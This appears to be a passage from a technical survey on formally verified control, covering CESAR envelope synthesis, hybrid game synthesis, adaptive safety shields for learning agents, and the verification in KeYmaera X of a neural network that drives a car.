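Step 1 avoids the endless backward computation that can occur in infinite-state games. Braking at every decision has the same effect as braking continuously, so CESAR can replace the loop with one stretch of motion and solve the equation for that motion.

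Some tasks require the controller to switch actions. In one example, a robot moves at constant speed V along a corridor and has to turn into a side passage before it reaches a dead end. No single action is safe forever from the first corridor, so CESAR allows one switch and finds that the turn is possible if VT, the distance the robot travels between decisions, is less than the width of the passage. At 1 m/s and with a passage 2 m wide, the robot's decisions must be less than two seconds apart. A finite grid could not represent the corridors because they are infinitely long.

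A fixed number of switches is not always enough. For example, a car that must drive around a circular track at constant speed has to keep steering forever, so CESAR would miss the car's safe states.

| Task | Synthesis (s) | Check in KeYmaera X (s) | Most permissive envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on level track | 14 | 9 | yes |
| Sled swerving around a wall | 20 | 8 | yes |
| Car at a changing traffic light | 49 | 44 | yes |
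| Opening a parachute | 46 | 8 | not shown |
| Car that drives in curves | 26 | 9 | not shown |
| Cooling system | 49 | 20 | yes |
| Robot in a corridor | 20 | 8 | yes |
| Power station | 26 | 17 | yes |

KeYmaera X confirmed that all eight envelopes are safe. Kabra and colleagues did the tests in the last column by hand. The two tasks without a "yes" have equations whose solutions are not polynomials, so CESAR used invariants from another tool. The resulting envelope for the curving car is slightly too strict because it forbids a turn if an obstacle lies anywhere on the circle, even if the car would have time to change direction before reaching it.

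The train model in this table is far simpler than the FRA model because it leaves out slope, curvature, drag and brake build-up. CESAR also has to eliminate "for all" and "there is" from its formulas, which can be very slow. One task hadn't finished after more than 20 minutes, but it took only 26 seconds when Kabra and colleagues simplified the formulas along the way.

*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to goals such as eventually reaching a destination, and to controllers that choose a real number instead of an action from a list. The method attaches a formula to every point in the program where a player may have to decide. In one example, the controller must keep x above 0 while the environment lets x change at speed v for any length of time. The controller may first add a fixed amount a to v any number of times, or subtract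 1 from v and choose a new a. Working backwards through the program gives the conditions: x must be above 0 in either case, subtracting requires v ≥ 1, and adding requires v ≥ 0 or a > 0. If v is −3 and a is 2, two additions are enough to make v positive.

### Proofs as shields for learning agents

Fulton and Platzer proposed in 2018 that a learning agent choose only among actions that pass such a check, during and after training. Under this approach, a cautious model stays cautious however much the agent learns about its surroundings. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness.

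In the example, a train does not respond exactly as commanded. Its acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The proof uses limits on both numbers, and the shield tightens these limits as measurements arrive. If a train moving at 20 m/s is commanded to brake at 0.5 m/s², and θ is known only to be at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.05, the guaranteed braking is 0.35 m/s² and the train may need up to 571 m to stop. If measurements raise the limit on θ to 0.95 and lower the limit on φ to 0.01, it needs at most 430 m. The proof covers every value of the limits, so it does not have to be repeated when they change.

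The same method works for a track whose slope the agent has to measure. Between measurements, the upper limit on the slope's effect rises with the distance travelled, much like the limit on slope changes in the FRA controller.

Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is now probabilistic. The designer sets a total risk, such as one in a million, and each new estimate uses up part of it. The agent may choose how to weight the measurements only before seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep only the readings that allow it to go faster, and the calculated risk would be wrong. Feng and colleagues note that an algorithm can decide all the required proof steps if the unknowns are plain numbers and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions. If an unknown is a function, such as the track's slope, a person may have to help with the proof.

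Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied dL to a neural network that drives a car on a motorway. They proved that a car following certain conditions never collides with the car ahead or behind in its lane, even if its reaction time and braking power vary within limits. A shield can use these conditions to pick the network's most probable safe action. No shield is needed if a verification program shows that the network satisfies the conditions in every state the invariant allows. The invariant then holds after each step, so checking single decisions is enough to cover a trip of any length.

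Two networks trained in the simulator supplied for the task failed this test, and Prebet and colleagues found numerous counterexamples. They attribute part of the problem to the simulator, which did not match the written specification behind the proof. They tried to remove the inconsistencies, but the counterexamples still indicated problems in the training environment. A network can learn to drive safely in such a simulator and still break the proved conditions, because the simulated cars move differently from those in the model.
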